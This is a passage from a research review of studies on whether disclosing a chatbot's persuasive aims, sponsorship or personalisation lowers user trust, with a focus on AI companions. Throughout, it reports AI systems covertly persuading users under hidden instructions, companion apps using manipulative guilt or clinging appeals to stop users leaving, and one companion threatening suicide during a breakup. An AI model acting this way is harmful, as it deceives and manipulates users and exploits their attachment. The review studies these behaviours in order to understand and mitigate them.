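A user who learns that a chatbot was designed to persuade her could distrust the chatbot, the organisation behind it, or every AI she uses. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did not turn sharply against the chatbot. By the study's estimates, someone who began with a neutral opinion of the policy would have rated the chatbot's warmth at about 64 out of 100 after seeing the AI label and 59 after reading its instructions. Agreement with "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me" would have risen from about 2.6 to 3.2 out of 7, which is below the midpoint of 4. Even people who had read that the chatbot had been told to change their minds and hide the fact tended to deny that it had tried to manipulate them.

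The questions about manipulation and warmth measure trust only indirectly. The manipulation question comes closer to measuring perceived honesty and goodwill, but neither covers the chatbot's ability or whether the person would confide in it or let it make a decision for her. The experiment provides good evidence that a notice of intent reduces the chatbot's influence and that people think somewhat less of it, but less evidence about how much trust they lose.

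People's opinion of a chatbot can also fall without its influence falling. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people debate a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset, and halfway through told them that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupil size. Participants then rated it as less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards its position about as much as before. This could reflect chance, because the study was so small, or fatigue, because the notice always came at the midpoint. It may also matter that the notice described what the chatbot could measure and not what it was trying to do.

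The campaign behind the British chatbot lost about as much standing as the chatbot did. Support for penalties rose by 0.28 standard deviations, the acceptability of the campaign's methods fell by 0.24, and warmth towards the chatbot fell by 0.22. The questions about penalties included whether an organisation that used this approach was untrustworthy, so the researchers asked about trust in the sponsor more directly than about trust in the chatbot. The campaign had no name and no history with participants. They might have forgiven a well-liked company more easily, or lost more trust in it.

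Telling people that they are talking to a machine can also lower their trust in the company that uses it. In *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025) had 160 young Europeans order a pizza through a chatbot. People trusted the delivery company less when the chatbot introduced itself with the words "I am a chatbot" than when it did not, although it took their orders equally well. In the British study, the AI label did not reduce trust in the campaign.

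Two follow-up experiments may help explain the contrast. In one, the loss of trust disappeared when the chatbot had a more sociable style. In the other, people who considered machines inferior to humans trusted the firm less if the reminder came during the conversation, but not if it came beforehand. A companion is about as sociable as a chatbot can be, so an identity notice would probably do little to reduce trust in its operator. De Cicco and colleagues gave their chatbot no hidden goal, so they did not test whether a sociable style would also soften the reaction to one.

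Whether distrust extends to AI in general is less certain. Orchinik and Rand measured trust in generative AI before and after the chat, and their warnings lowered it by 0.83 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.35 to a gain of 0.69). The warnings may have caused a small loss of trust, but not a large one. This is reassuring, especially since they were about language models as a class.

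DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that telling people a chatbot is politically biased can reduce their trust in AI chatbots generally. ChatGPT tried to correct an economic misconception held by each of 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that trade deficits make a country poorer. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added information about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. It reduced persuasion by 28%, general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, and willingness to use AI again to challenge one's opinions by 0.20 standard deviations.

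These two results are closer than they seem. If answers on a 100-point trust scale have a standard deviation of 25, a drop of 0.10 standard deviations is 2.5 points, just outside Orchinik and Rand's interval. There may also be a real difference between the warnings. Bias in the training data would affect everything a model produces, whereas an instruction to persuade applies only where someone has written one. A user who learns that a supplement maker paid for one recommendation has good reason to doubt the app, but much less to doubt an unrelated assistant at work. No study has compared these two kinds of warning directly.

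### Why shopping labels did less than political warnings

Notices about persuasion reduced its effect by about half in the political experiments, but by only about a sixth in the bookshop, where the reduction was not significant. The experiments differ in so many other ways that it would be premature to conclude that disclosure works for politics but not for commerce.

The most obvious difference is the wording. The bookshop's labels described the books, whereas the British card described the chatbot and the American warning described what one-sided advice looks like. This would fit with Salvi and colleagues' suspicion that shoppers did not use the labels to judge the chatbot, but the researchers did not test a differently worded notice.

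A rough calculation supports their suspicion. Among people who took in the British card, the estimated reduction was 8.6 points, or about 65% of the usual shift. In the bookshop, the warning and labels increased the share of people who noticed any bias by only 17.6 percentage points. If noticing bias protected a shopper as much as taking in the card protected a British participant, the labels should have reduced persuasion by

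$$0.176 \times 65\% \approx 11\%$$

The actual estimate was about 17%. The match may be a coincidence, since noticing bias is different from remembering a card. But the labels may have failed mainly because most shoppers still believed the chatbot was impartial, not because shoppers who noticed its bias bought the books anyway.

Attention could also have contributed. British participants had to spend at least ten seconds on a page where all they could do was read the card. Nobody has varied that waiting time, so its effect is unknown. The bookshop's labels were on screen throughout the task, so shoppers probably had plenty of opportunity to see them.

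The choice of outcome may matter more. Suppose the chatbot's praise leads a reader to rate a promoted book 9 out of 10 and its best rival 6. If the sponsorship label makes her take two points off the promoted book, she still chooses it, and the experiment records no effect. An opinion scale would have captured the two-point drop. People discussing a policy can also keep their original opinion, but shoppers had to choose a book, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online. A suspicious shopper therefore had little to go on except the chatbot's descriptions. Asking shoppers to rate each book would show whether labels lower their enthusiasm without changing their choice.

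Differences in the stakes are a weaker explanation, because participants had little to lose from either a disappointing free book or a survey answer about a policy. British participants rated the importance of their assigned policy at only about 43 out of 100. One of the American studies included a choice about where to send a $100 donation, but combined it with four opinion questions into a single score. None of these experiments involved anything like a month's supply of a remedy that a user takes every night.

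Finally, some of the contrast may be due to chance, depending on how it is measured. Allowing for sampling error, the British card removed between 34% and 71% of the usual shift, while the bookshop's labels removed 36% at most. These ranges barely overlap. In standard deviations, however, the card reduced persuasion by 0.25 and the labels by about 0.12, and samples of this size could produce that gap by chance. The bookshop study also compared groups recruited in different months. To find out whether commerce makes the difference, researchers would have to give shoppers a card like the British one, showing the chatbot's instructions, and assign the notices at random.

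### Notices that people see every day

Participants in all the political experiments saw the notice once, just before a single conversation. Someone who talks to a companion every evening would see it hundreds of times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect may weaken as people get used to the notice, and De Cicco and colleagues compare notices before a chat to the cookie requests that people accept without reading. In the research on sponsored content, the damage to brands also shrank over the years, but there is no equivalent figure for chatbots.

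A user can stop reading a notice and still remember what was in it. Once the woman knows that her companion promotes a particular remedy, she doesn't need a nightly reminder to be careful about that remedy. But if the sponsor changes and the banner looks the same as it did last month, she is unlikely to discover that the companion now promotes a mattress company or a loan.

The notice may also be irrelevant most of the time. In the British study, the chatbot argued for the policy in nearly every message, so the warning was always useful. A companion might mention a sponsor twice in a hundred conversations. A user who saw the same warning in all hundred would reasonably conclude that it seldom matters. Showing the notice only with the sponsored recommendation would avoid this problem, but it would not warn the user while the companion was leading up to the recommendation, for instance by asking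 about her sleep.

DiGiuseppe and Robison call for tests in repeated, real-world use. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, also point out that most experiments on AI persuasion never measure how much people trusted the system as a partner beforehand. This matters little for a chatbot that is new to the user, because there is no relationship to measure. But if someone has used a companion for eight months, their earlier trust could make them dismiss the notice or be much more upset by it, and an average across users could hide both reactions.

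## Whether attachment to a companion softens or deepens the loss of trust

After eight months with her companion, the woman with the sleep remedy might remember its kindness on so many evenings and either excuse it or feel betrayed as a result.

### How the same history can work both ways

Suppose that before reading about the payment, she is 95% sure the companion is on her side, while a newcomer to the app is 60% sure. Suppose also that a hidden payment is five times as likely in a companion that is not on its user's side as in one that is. Both of them should then revise their beliefs by the same rule:

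$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{payment} \mid \text{on her side})}{P(\text{payment} \mid \text{not on her side})} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1}{5}$$

The newcomer's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.3 (60% to 23% as a probability), and the woman's fall from 19 to 3.8 (95% to 79%). The same news lowers the newcomer's probability by 37 percentage points and the woman's by only 16, so here attachment softens the loss.

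This assumes that eight months of kindness still count as evidence of goodwill. But a companion instructed to sell might have asked about her sleep and remembered her sister's name just as often. If she comes to think so, those months are no longer evidence of goodwill, and her confidence returns to the newcomer's 60%. Learning of the payment then lowers it to 23%, as it does for the newcomer, for a total fall of 72 points. Her reinterpretation of the kindness is the change of meaning that Friestad and Wright described.

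On this account of betrayal, an attached user loses more trust than a newcomer but doesn't necessarily end up with less. She would end up with less only if she had a further grievance, such as having told the companion things she would never have told a salesman. A researcher who measures trust only after users learn of the persuasive design can't distinguish a user who has lost a lot of trust from one who never had much.

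She may also avoid the second line of thought to protect her confidence in the companion, as the hospital patients may have done with their doctors. The outcome might depend on how harmful the persuasion is, too. She could forgive the companion for promoting a harmless herbal remedy but not for pushing her towards a loan she can't repay.

### Followers and the influencers they like

The closest human evidence is about parasocial relationships, people's one-sided bonds with media figures who do not know them. An AI companion differs from a celebrity because it answers and remembers the user, but in both cases someone can profit from the closeness the person feels.

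Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017), in *This Post Is Sponsored*, showed 409 people in the Netherlands a Facebook feed with a picture of the footballer David Beckham drinking Illy coffee. Some saw it as Beckham's post and others as Illy's, with or without Facebook's "Sponsored" label. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the post was advertising. Without a label, the average was 6.07 for Illy's post and 4.98 for Beckham's. Among people who noticed the label, it was 6.13 for Illy's and 6.07 for Beckham's.

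The label made a difference only on Beckham's post, because people already knew why Illy, a coffee company, would post pictures of coffee. People who recognised a post as advertising also tended to distrust it more. By making people more likely to recognise the advertising, the label raised distrust of Beckham's post by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale and distrust of Illy's by 0.02.

These figures leave out the 133 people who did not recognise the label afterwards, 59% of those who had it on screen, though a statistical check found no sign that excluding them biased the results. The experiment suggests that people find a commercial motive harder to spot in a personal source, so they learn more from a label there. A user might likewise learn more from a notice about the companion's own recommendations than from one on the company's banner. But Boerman and colleagues did not measure how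 attached participants were to Beckham, so the experiment does not show whether fondness for a companion would change a user's reaction.

In *Beyond likes*, Breves, Liebers and colleagues (2025) summarise two of their 2021 papers on influencer advertising. A stronger parasocial relationship did not significantly affect whether people recognised an influencer's post as advertising, but it made them judge the advertising more kindly. Followers were also easier to persuade than non-followers. The researchers' explanation, which resembles the first calculation above, is that after weeks or months of pleasant contact, followers already see the influencer as trustworthy, so they assume that she promotes a product because she uses and likes it.

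This is the best support for the softening prediction, but people choose whom to follow, and someone who finds an influencer's advertising irritating is less likely to become or remain a follower. The followers were also judging advertising as they normally encountered it, and none had found out that a friendly question from months ago was part of a sales pitch.

In a 2025 experiment with 220 German social media users, Breves and colleagues tested whether romantic feelings strengthen the effect. They compared influencers of a gender the participant was attracted to with influencers who had no such romantic potential. Romantic potential had no significant overall effect on how participants judged the advertising or whether they intended to buy. It did have an indirect effect through emotional love, but not through physical attraction. Emotional affection took longer to develop than physical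 attraction, which formed fairly quickly. A ten-minute experiment with a chatbot may therefore be too short to capture the kind of attachment that matters most.

Breves and colleagues also describe a 2023 survey by Gong and Huang about otome games, mobile games with romantic storylines written for women. Players with stronger romantic bonds to the characters were more inclined to make purchases in the game, but friendly bonds had no significant link to buying. These characters are more like AI companions than Beckham is, because a company invents them and sells access to them. But the survey only measured correlations, and enthusiasm for the game may lead players both to fall for the characters and to spend more.

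Children show a similar pattern. *It's Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos*, a study of how children regard food marketing by YouTubers, reports that children were less sceptical when they felt they knew the YouTuber well. Many also gave disclosures no real weight when judging the product. One ten-year-old girl preferred YouTubers to television advertisements because viewers might know the person on YouTube. Children have less persuasion knowledge than adults, so the study can't show that adults would reason this way about a companion.

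It is less clear whether disclosure helps or hurts an influencer. *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,531 effect sizes from 251 papers and found that followers' sense of belonging to the influencer's community was among the strongest influences on their attitudes. It describes earlier findings on disclosure as contradictory, with some studies reporting that it damages attitudes and intentions to buy and others reporting the opposite. MediaCat's *Study*, a trade-press account of research on Instagram, quotes researchers who say that clear and consistent disclosure can neutralise bad reactions to sponsored posts while reinforcing the effect of parasocial relationships on intentions to buy. If that holds for companions, an operator could profit more from showing an honest label to devoted users than to strangers, which would encourage openness but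 not necessarily benefit users financially.

### Three weeks with an assistant that recommended lemonade

*Persuasion at First Sight?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 242 people in the Netherlands used a virtual assistant that, unlike an influencer, talked privately with each of them. The researchers invited them to chat with it every weekday for three weeks. It greeted them, asked what they felt like eating and suggested a recipe, taking more of their preferences into account as the weeks went on. On the fifth, tenth and fifteenth days, it also recommended a lemonade from Belvoir, a little-known brand, to go with the meal.

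| Average rating (1–7) | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant | 4.76 | 4.74 | 4.81 |
| Attitude to the lemonade brand | 4.55 | 4.76 | 4.91 |
| Intention to buy it | 4.04 | 4.07 | 4.30 |

The trust questionnaire covered ability, honesty and goodwill, with statements such as "This virtual assistant puts my interests first". Trust hardly changed, even though the assistant had promoted the same brand three times. At each measurement, people who trusted the assistant more also liked the brand more, and the correlation rose from .37 to .53.

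Some people are more trusting than others, which alone could produce such correlations. Ischen and colleagues therefore also compared each person with their own average. People who trusted the assistant more than usual on day 10 liked the brand more than usual on day 15 (standardised effect of 0.34). The same link did not appear between days 5 and 10, and trust never predicted a later rise in intentions to buy. Chatting more often did not increase trust either, but almost everyone chatted nearly every day, so there was little variation to analyse.

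Everyone received the lemonade recommendations, so familiarity alone may have made the brand more popular. The result still suggests that an assistant can recommend a product for weeks without losing its users' trust. This would benefit an operator with a hidden sponsor, at least until someone discovers the sponsorship.

The researchers told participants at the end that they had included the brands only for the experiment, but reported no measure of trust after that. Repeating the same questionnaire would have shown whether participants still trusted the assistant as they had during the three weeks. Even that result might not apply to companions, because a recipe assistant is very different from a confidant, and learning that a brand was part of an experiment is different from learning that its manufacturer paid.

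### Companions that plead with users to stay

A companion may try to persuade users to stay in a conversation rather than to buy a product. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user on six apps, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and say goodbye. Of the 1,000 replies from PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai, 37.4% contained a manipulative appeal, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the 200 replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, contained one. Since the appeals came after such short chats, they seem to be part of how these products normally behave and not a response to a deepening relationship.

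The researchers then tested five kinds of appeal. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting. In another, 1,137 other people imagined using a companion app, read one goodbye and the reply to it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to stop using the app.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
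|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

De Freitas and colleagues summarise the first two columns as a rise in engagement of up to 14 times. That figure is high partly because people who received a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing afterwards. The most successful appeal kept people for about 80 extra seconds. Curiosity and anger explained why they stayed, but enjoyment and guilt did not. Among 250 people who wrote back after an appeal, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% answered politely.

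People rated all five appeals as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but only three made them significantly more likely to want to quit. The hint that Jessie had one more thing to say kept people longest without increasing their wish to leave. Recognising manipulation apparently isn't enough to drive people away, which is some evidence against the view that persuasion knowledge protects them. The three appeals that did drive people away were needy or controlling, so people may have been reacting to unpleasant behaviour as much as to a hidden aim.

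The researchers also tested whether users are easier to keep from leaving when they have spent longer with a companion. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, hinting that the companion had more to say worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. Ten extra minutes is hardly enough to form an attachment, and curiosity may not depend on a relationship, though guilt probably does. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to have little effect on strangers, and it may be much stronger in someone who has used the same companion for months. They list the effect of repeated exposure on trust as a question for future research.

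### What users say when they suspect a motive

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. The relationships had lasted from about a month to two years, and ten were ongoing. Thirteen participants also shared excerpts from their chats. Two of the women suspected a hidden goal, though the researchers had not told anyone about one.

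One user, aged 20, had been with her companion on the app Maoxiang for one to two years. She thought his unprompted messages might "partly be the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". In the same answer, she said he might be afraid of being ignored and might feel alive only while talking to her. She did not seem to think the two explanations conflicted.

The other user, aged 23, had a companion on an app called BIMOBIMO. He would block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay to continue. She could see how this made money for the app. Yet when she recalled asking whether he would look for her if he came into the real world, she concluded that he probably did love her.

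Both women stayed, and both seem to have kept the commercial explanation apart from their feelings about the companion. This fits the prediction that attachment softens the loss of trust. But they had only suspicions, which left more room for a kind interpretation than reading the instructions would have. Chen and Hiniker did not measure trust, so we can't infer from either woman's staying that she thought her companion honest. People who left an app in disgust may also have been less willing to volunteer for an interview about it.

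Participants who described wanting to leave talked more about how the companion treated them than about money. A 21-year-old woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, and he threatened to kill himself. She told the researchers that she was now scared to try another AI relationship. A 20-year-old man wanted to give up Kindroid but went back because the animated characters looked so alive, which suggests that continued use is not a reliable sign of trust.

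Several participants were used to believing one thing and feeling another. A man who had a relationship with ChatGPT said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that he still felt she existed. If people can live with that, they may also be able to know that a companion has a sponsor and still feel that it cares about them. A user could then read a clear notice, believe it, and feel much the same during the next conversation.

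### Blaming the company and keeping the character

An attached user could keep trusting her companion by blaming the company. She might think the character recommended the remedy only because someone made it do so. The young Snapchat users, who had no strong bond with their chatbot, distrusted it because they distrusted the company behind it.

De Freitas and colleagues' results show that people can blame both the company and the companion itself. Participants rated the firm's liability at 58 out of 100 when the imagined companion gave a neutral goodbye, and at 76 when it grabbed the user's arm or said that it needed her. Some people who had taken part in the live chats discussed them on Reddit and described the chatbot itself as clingy or possessive, like a former friend or partner. The liability question was specifically about a company's responsibility, whereas the Reddit users chose their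 own words. Researchers who ask only about the app may therefore miss what people think of the character.

Replika's history suggests how much this distinction could matter. About half of the app's users were in romantic relationships with their companions. In 2023 its operator abruptly removed erotic role-play. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas and three co-authors treated the change as a natural experiment. They proposed that users cared about identity continuity, the sense that the companion is still the same one. De Freitas and colleagues later described users' reactions as resembling grief.

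*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes similar reactions to other changes, including the launch of GPT-5. It cites an analysis of Reddit posts around 30 disruptions to AI companions, which found that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings rose immediately afterwards. The paper proposes that users first judge whether the companion is still the one they knew, and mourn it and want it back only if they conclude that it has gone. They may conclude this when a change affects several of the features they recognise it by and they can't fit the new behaviour into their picture of it.

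None of this is evidence about lost trust in a persuader. Replika's users lost a companion's familiar behaviour, and they could grieve for the character while blaming the company that changed it. The sleep-remedy case differs because nothing about the companion changes when the woman reads her settings. If the instruction to sell was there all along, she can't easily separate an innocent character from the company's interference, because she has only known the companion with that instruction. This might be easier if the payment began last month, since she could then think of the companion as honest until somebody tampered with it. A notice that gave the starting date would help.

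Whom a user blames affects how much she relies on the companion as well as how she feels. Suppose she learns that it was designed to persuade her, and she then distrusts the company but still trusts the character. Her answers to a survey about the app would show a sharp fall in trust, but she might still take the character's advice about sleep that evening. A notice that blamed only the company could leave her as easy to persuade as before.

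### Why results from strangers' chatbots may not carry over

None of the studies in this section measured the trust of long-standing companion users after they were told about a persuasive goal. The closest is Yun, Taranova and Wang's study of Day, but its participants had known that companion for only a month.

A participant who felt cheated in the bookshop experiment could take the dollar and forget the chatbot, but a companion's user would have to either give up the companion or keep using something she no longer trusts. Her behaviour may therefore change less than that of someone with no attachment to the chatbot, even if she is more upset. Anyone who counted only purchases or daily visits would mistake this smaller change for forgiveness.

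Long-standing users are also a self-selected group. Most people who found a companion manipulative in the first week have left, so those who remain after eight months were probably more trusting or more tolerant from the start. Comparing them with newcomers would mix the effects of attachment with those of personality. The same problem weakens comparisons between followers and non-followers.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning when people learn that a companion was designed to persuade them, since they can't randomly assign attachment itself. They could give volunteers the same companion with the same sponsor, tell half of them after a week and the other half after three months, and measure trust in the character and the company just before and just after. If the later group lost less trust, attachment would seem to soften the loss. If it lost more, attachment would seem to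 deepen it. Because the changes to Replika caused such distress, the researchers would also need to offer participants support.

They would have to follow up everyone who quit, too. Imagine 100 users whose trust in a companion averages 6 out of 7. After the notice, 30 of them feel betrayed, rate it 2 and delete the app, while the other 70 stay and rate it 5.5. The average for all 100 has fallen to

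$$\frac{30 \times 2 + 70 \times 5.5}{100} = 4.45$$

A survey inside the app would reach only the 70 users who stayed. It would show a loss of half a point when the real loss was more than three times as large, so the operator could honestly but wrongly report that its users had taken the news well.

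## Whether learning about personalisation lowers trust further

When the woman reads about the payment, she may also wonder why the companion suggested the remedy that night. If the settings showed that the companion had used eight months of stored conversations to choose the timing, she would learn how it used what she had told it in confidence, as well as who paid for the recommendation. Whether this should worry her depends partly on how much personalisation adds to persuasion, and in most experiments it has added little.

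### How much there is to disclose

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on personalised AI persuasion. In it, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person online for ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%) with GPT-4 that had these facts than with a human who didn't. With GPT-4 that lacked the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher than with that same human baseline, which was not a statistically significant difference.

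The value of the six facts is the ratio of those two results:

$$\frac{1 + 0.812}{1 + 0.219} \approx 1.49$$

Personalisation seemed to raise GPT-4's odds of success by about 49%. The original article called this gain significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in *Author Correction* (2026). The corrected interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so personalisation may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

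*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covers a far larger sample, 76,977 British adults whom models tried to persuade on political issues. The researchers personalised the models by putting each person's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, training models on conversations that included people's attitudes and demographics, or using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points out of 100 (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points. The two studies are consistent, because the interval from the debates is wide enough to include a very small gain.

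Research on written political messages also suggests that personalisation has at most a small effect on persuasion. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to readers' real attributes were no more persuasive than its best untailored message. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a small but consistent benefit from matching advertisements to readers' personalities, equivalent to persuading about 2,500 more people in every 100,000.

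However, users tell a companion far more in eight months than their age and party membership. *MERIT* (2026) describes an AI system for selling insurance that keeps a summary of each conversation, a running estimate of how persuadable the customer is, and a record of the customer's past concessions. Its developers built it around artificial personas, so its effectiveness with real customers is unknown. But a companion's operator could store the same kinds of information, and a user who accepts a stored note about her insomnia might be appalled to find a score for how persuadable she is.

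In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. But the type of personalisation affected how much people shared and how they received advice. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and co-authors, in which access to past chats did not make an AI more likeable but did make people see it more as a friend than a tool.

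Neither chatbot was selling anything. But if memory makes a companion seem more like a friend, users could lose more trust when they discover it has a sponsor, even if memory does little to make its sales pitch more persuasive.

### Warnings about tailored messages

Microtargeting means adapting messages to the traits of individuals or small groups. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested whether a warning reduces its effect, which matters for targeting notices in political advertising. Across three studies, each of the 1,767 participants saw 15 real political advertisements from Facebook. Ten matched the person's level of openness to experience, a personality trait, and five did not. A pop-up over five of the matching advertisements warned of possible microtargeting and stayed until the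 person closed it.

People rated how persuasive each advertisement was on a five-point scale. Matching advertisements scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than non-matching ones, and the pop-up lowered their scores by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points in the three studies. Only the last drop was significant. In equivalence tests, the pop-up's effect was reliably smaller than 0.126 points, so Carrella and colleagues conclude that it made no practical difference.

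That limit is large compared with the whole advantage of targeting, which is about 0.2 points. A pop-up that removed more than half the advantage could have passed the same test. Weighting the three results by their precision and averaging them gives a drop of about 0.04 points, roughly a quarter of the average advantage. So the studies are good evidence that the warning left most of the advantage intact, but weaker evidence that it had no effect.

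The comparison may also understate the effect of warnings. The researchers told participants beforehand that the pop-up would appear on some but not all of the targeted advertisements, so people had reason to suspect the unmarked ones too. In the American experiments on political chatbots, a general warning worked about as well as one that named the model's side. If the same was true here, the instructions alone may have produced most of the effect a warning could have.

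Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people may have read the warning as confirmation that an advertisement suited them. They add that participants had knowingly supplied the personality data in earlier surveys, which may have made its use more acceptable. The researchers removed the advertisers' names and did not measure trust in them, so a reader who saw the warning could have found a message just as persuasive but trusted its sender much less.

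### When ratings fall and opinions still move

Wei and colleagues used heart-rate and pupil data in a virtual-reality experiment to test personalisation that a user could hardly notice. Each person had two conversations before the researchers revealed the sensing and two afterwards. In one conversation of each pair, the chatbot received the data and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

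Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not, a gap of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Afterwards, the gap was 0.33 points (−0.11 to 0.78), which was not statistically significant.

People's opinions did not show the same change. Across the session, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without. This difference showed no clear change after the disclosure, though the study may have been too small to detect one.

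The overall fall in ratings at the midpoint was sudden, so gradual fatigue is a less likely explanation. But the disclosure always came at that point, so anything else that differed between the two halves could have caused the fall. To settle this, researchers would have to tell half the participants, chosen at random, about the sensing and leave the others unaware throughout.

People's ratings of persuasiveness partly reflect what they think of the persuader, and can change as soon as they learn something discreditable about it. Their opinions on the topic also depend on the arguments they have heard, and the disclosure doesn't make those arguments better or worse. Ratings and opinions can diverge without any disclosure as well. For example, one participant found the chatbot's points valid but kept a strong opinion. If a user rates a companion's advice lower after a notice, that is some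 evidence about her trust, but she may still be moving towards what it recommends.

The notice also gave participants little they could use. One knew about the sensing but said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." The chatbot with sensing also asked fewer questions. In an average conversation, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without sensing, so some of its persuasive effect may have come from a more assertive style. Someone who had learned only about the sensors would be watching for signs that the chatbot was reading her feelings, and might not notice that it was asking fewer questions.

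### Where the information came from

People object to some uses of their information much more than others. For *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019), Kim, Barasz and John asked 149 people to rate 30 ways Facebook might choose advertisements. Participants were more willing to accept advertisements based on their activity on Facebook (4.58 out of 7) than on their activity elsewhere (3.05). They were also more willing to accept advertisements based on facts they had stated (4.08) than on facts the company had inferred (3.11).

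Kim and colleagues compare these preferences to rules between friends. A woman may tell two friends that she is trying to lose weight and still object if one of them tells the other. She may also object if a friend guesses it, even correctly.

In two experiments, people then saw the same advertisement with different explanations of why they were seeing it. The figures are their average interest in visiting the shop and buying from it, on a scale from 1 to 7.

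| Advertisement | No explanation | More acceptable source | Less acceptable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online bookstore | 3.87 | 3.56 (clicks on this site) | 2.83 (clicks on another site) |
| Online art gallery | 2.96 | 3.10 (facts the person stated) | 2.52 (facts the company inferred) |

The less acceptable explanations significantly reduced interest, while the more acceptable ones made no significant difference. The drop from 3.87 to 2.83 is about 0.6 standard deviations, more than ten times the average effect of sponsorship notices on intentions. This counts against the view that disclosure barely changes what people do, though participants gave up nothing by saying they were less interested in an unfamiliar shop. The explanation also appeared right beside the advertisement, whereas most companies put it behind a button.

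Explaining why a product is recommended can help the seller if customers find the reason acceptable. Kim and colleagues ran two field trials on reward-scheme websites, where customers tend to trust the company. Users clicked on recommended products slightly more often when the heading attributed the recommendations to their clicks on the site (a rate of 0.10 against 0.09) or to what they had shared (0.12 against 0.08). Users who saw these explanations also spent more in the first trial, but not in the second.

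By these standards, an AI companion that used what its user had told it would be fairly acceptable, but Meta's plan to personalise its chatbot with people's activity on other companies' sites would not. But the experiments involved film choices and basic demographic facts. Someone who tells a companion about her debts has stated them herself, inside the app, and may still feel that she didn't share them so that it could sell her things. Kim and colleagues' two distinctions don't cover information that stays in the same place but is used for a new purpose.

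### Who else might be listening

Users may also care about who receives their information. *Sharing information with AI (versus a human) impairs brand trust* (Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli, 2024) reports experiments in which people imagined giving personal details to a company's AI or human representative. In one, people who imagined telling an AI about their savings trusted the bank about 0.4 standard deviations less than those who imagined telling a person.

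The researchers attribute this to the size of the audience people imagine. Participants expected an AI to pass their details to more people than a human representative would, and those who expected a larger audience felt more exploited and trusted the company less. When the researchers added that the call was encrypted and its details would stay private, trust among those who imagined disclosing to an AI rose from 3.96 to 4.66, and the gap between AI and human representatives shrank by about half.

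A companion may escape much of this suspicion because it seems human. Lefkeli and colleagues described a dating app that matched people using a plain algorithm, an AI with a human-like picture, or a human expert. Among people who first recalled an ordinary experience of sharing information with a company, average trust was 3.27 for the plain algorithm, 4.48 for the human-like AI and 4.39 for the expert. Among those who instead recalled feeling exploited by a company, trust in the human-like AI was lower, at 3.84. Trust in the plain algorithm was no lower in this group, perhaps because people trusted it so little to begin with.

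These participants imagined sharing information or recalled other companies, and none learned that the AI in front of them had exploited anyone. The results still suggest one way a notice about personalisation could lower trust. A woman who thinks of her companion as a single confidant might read that her chats helped select a sponsor's product and imagine the manufacturer's staff reading those chats. She would have good reason to be upset if the manufacturer did receive them, but if it received only sales totals, the operator could prevent some of her distrust by saying so in the notice.

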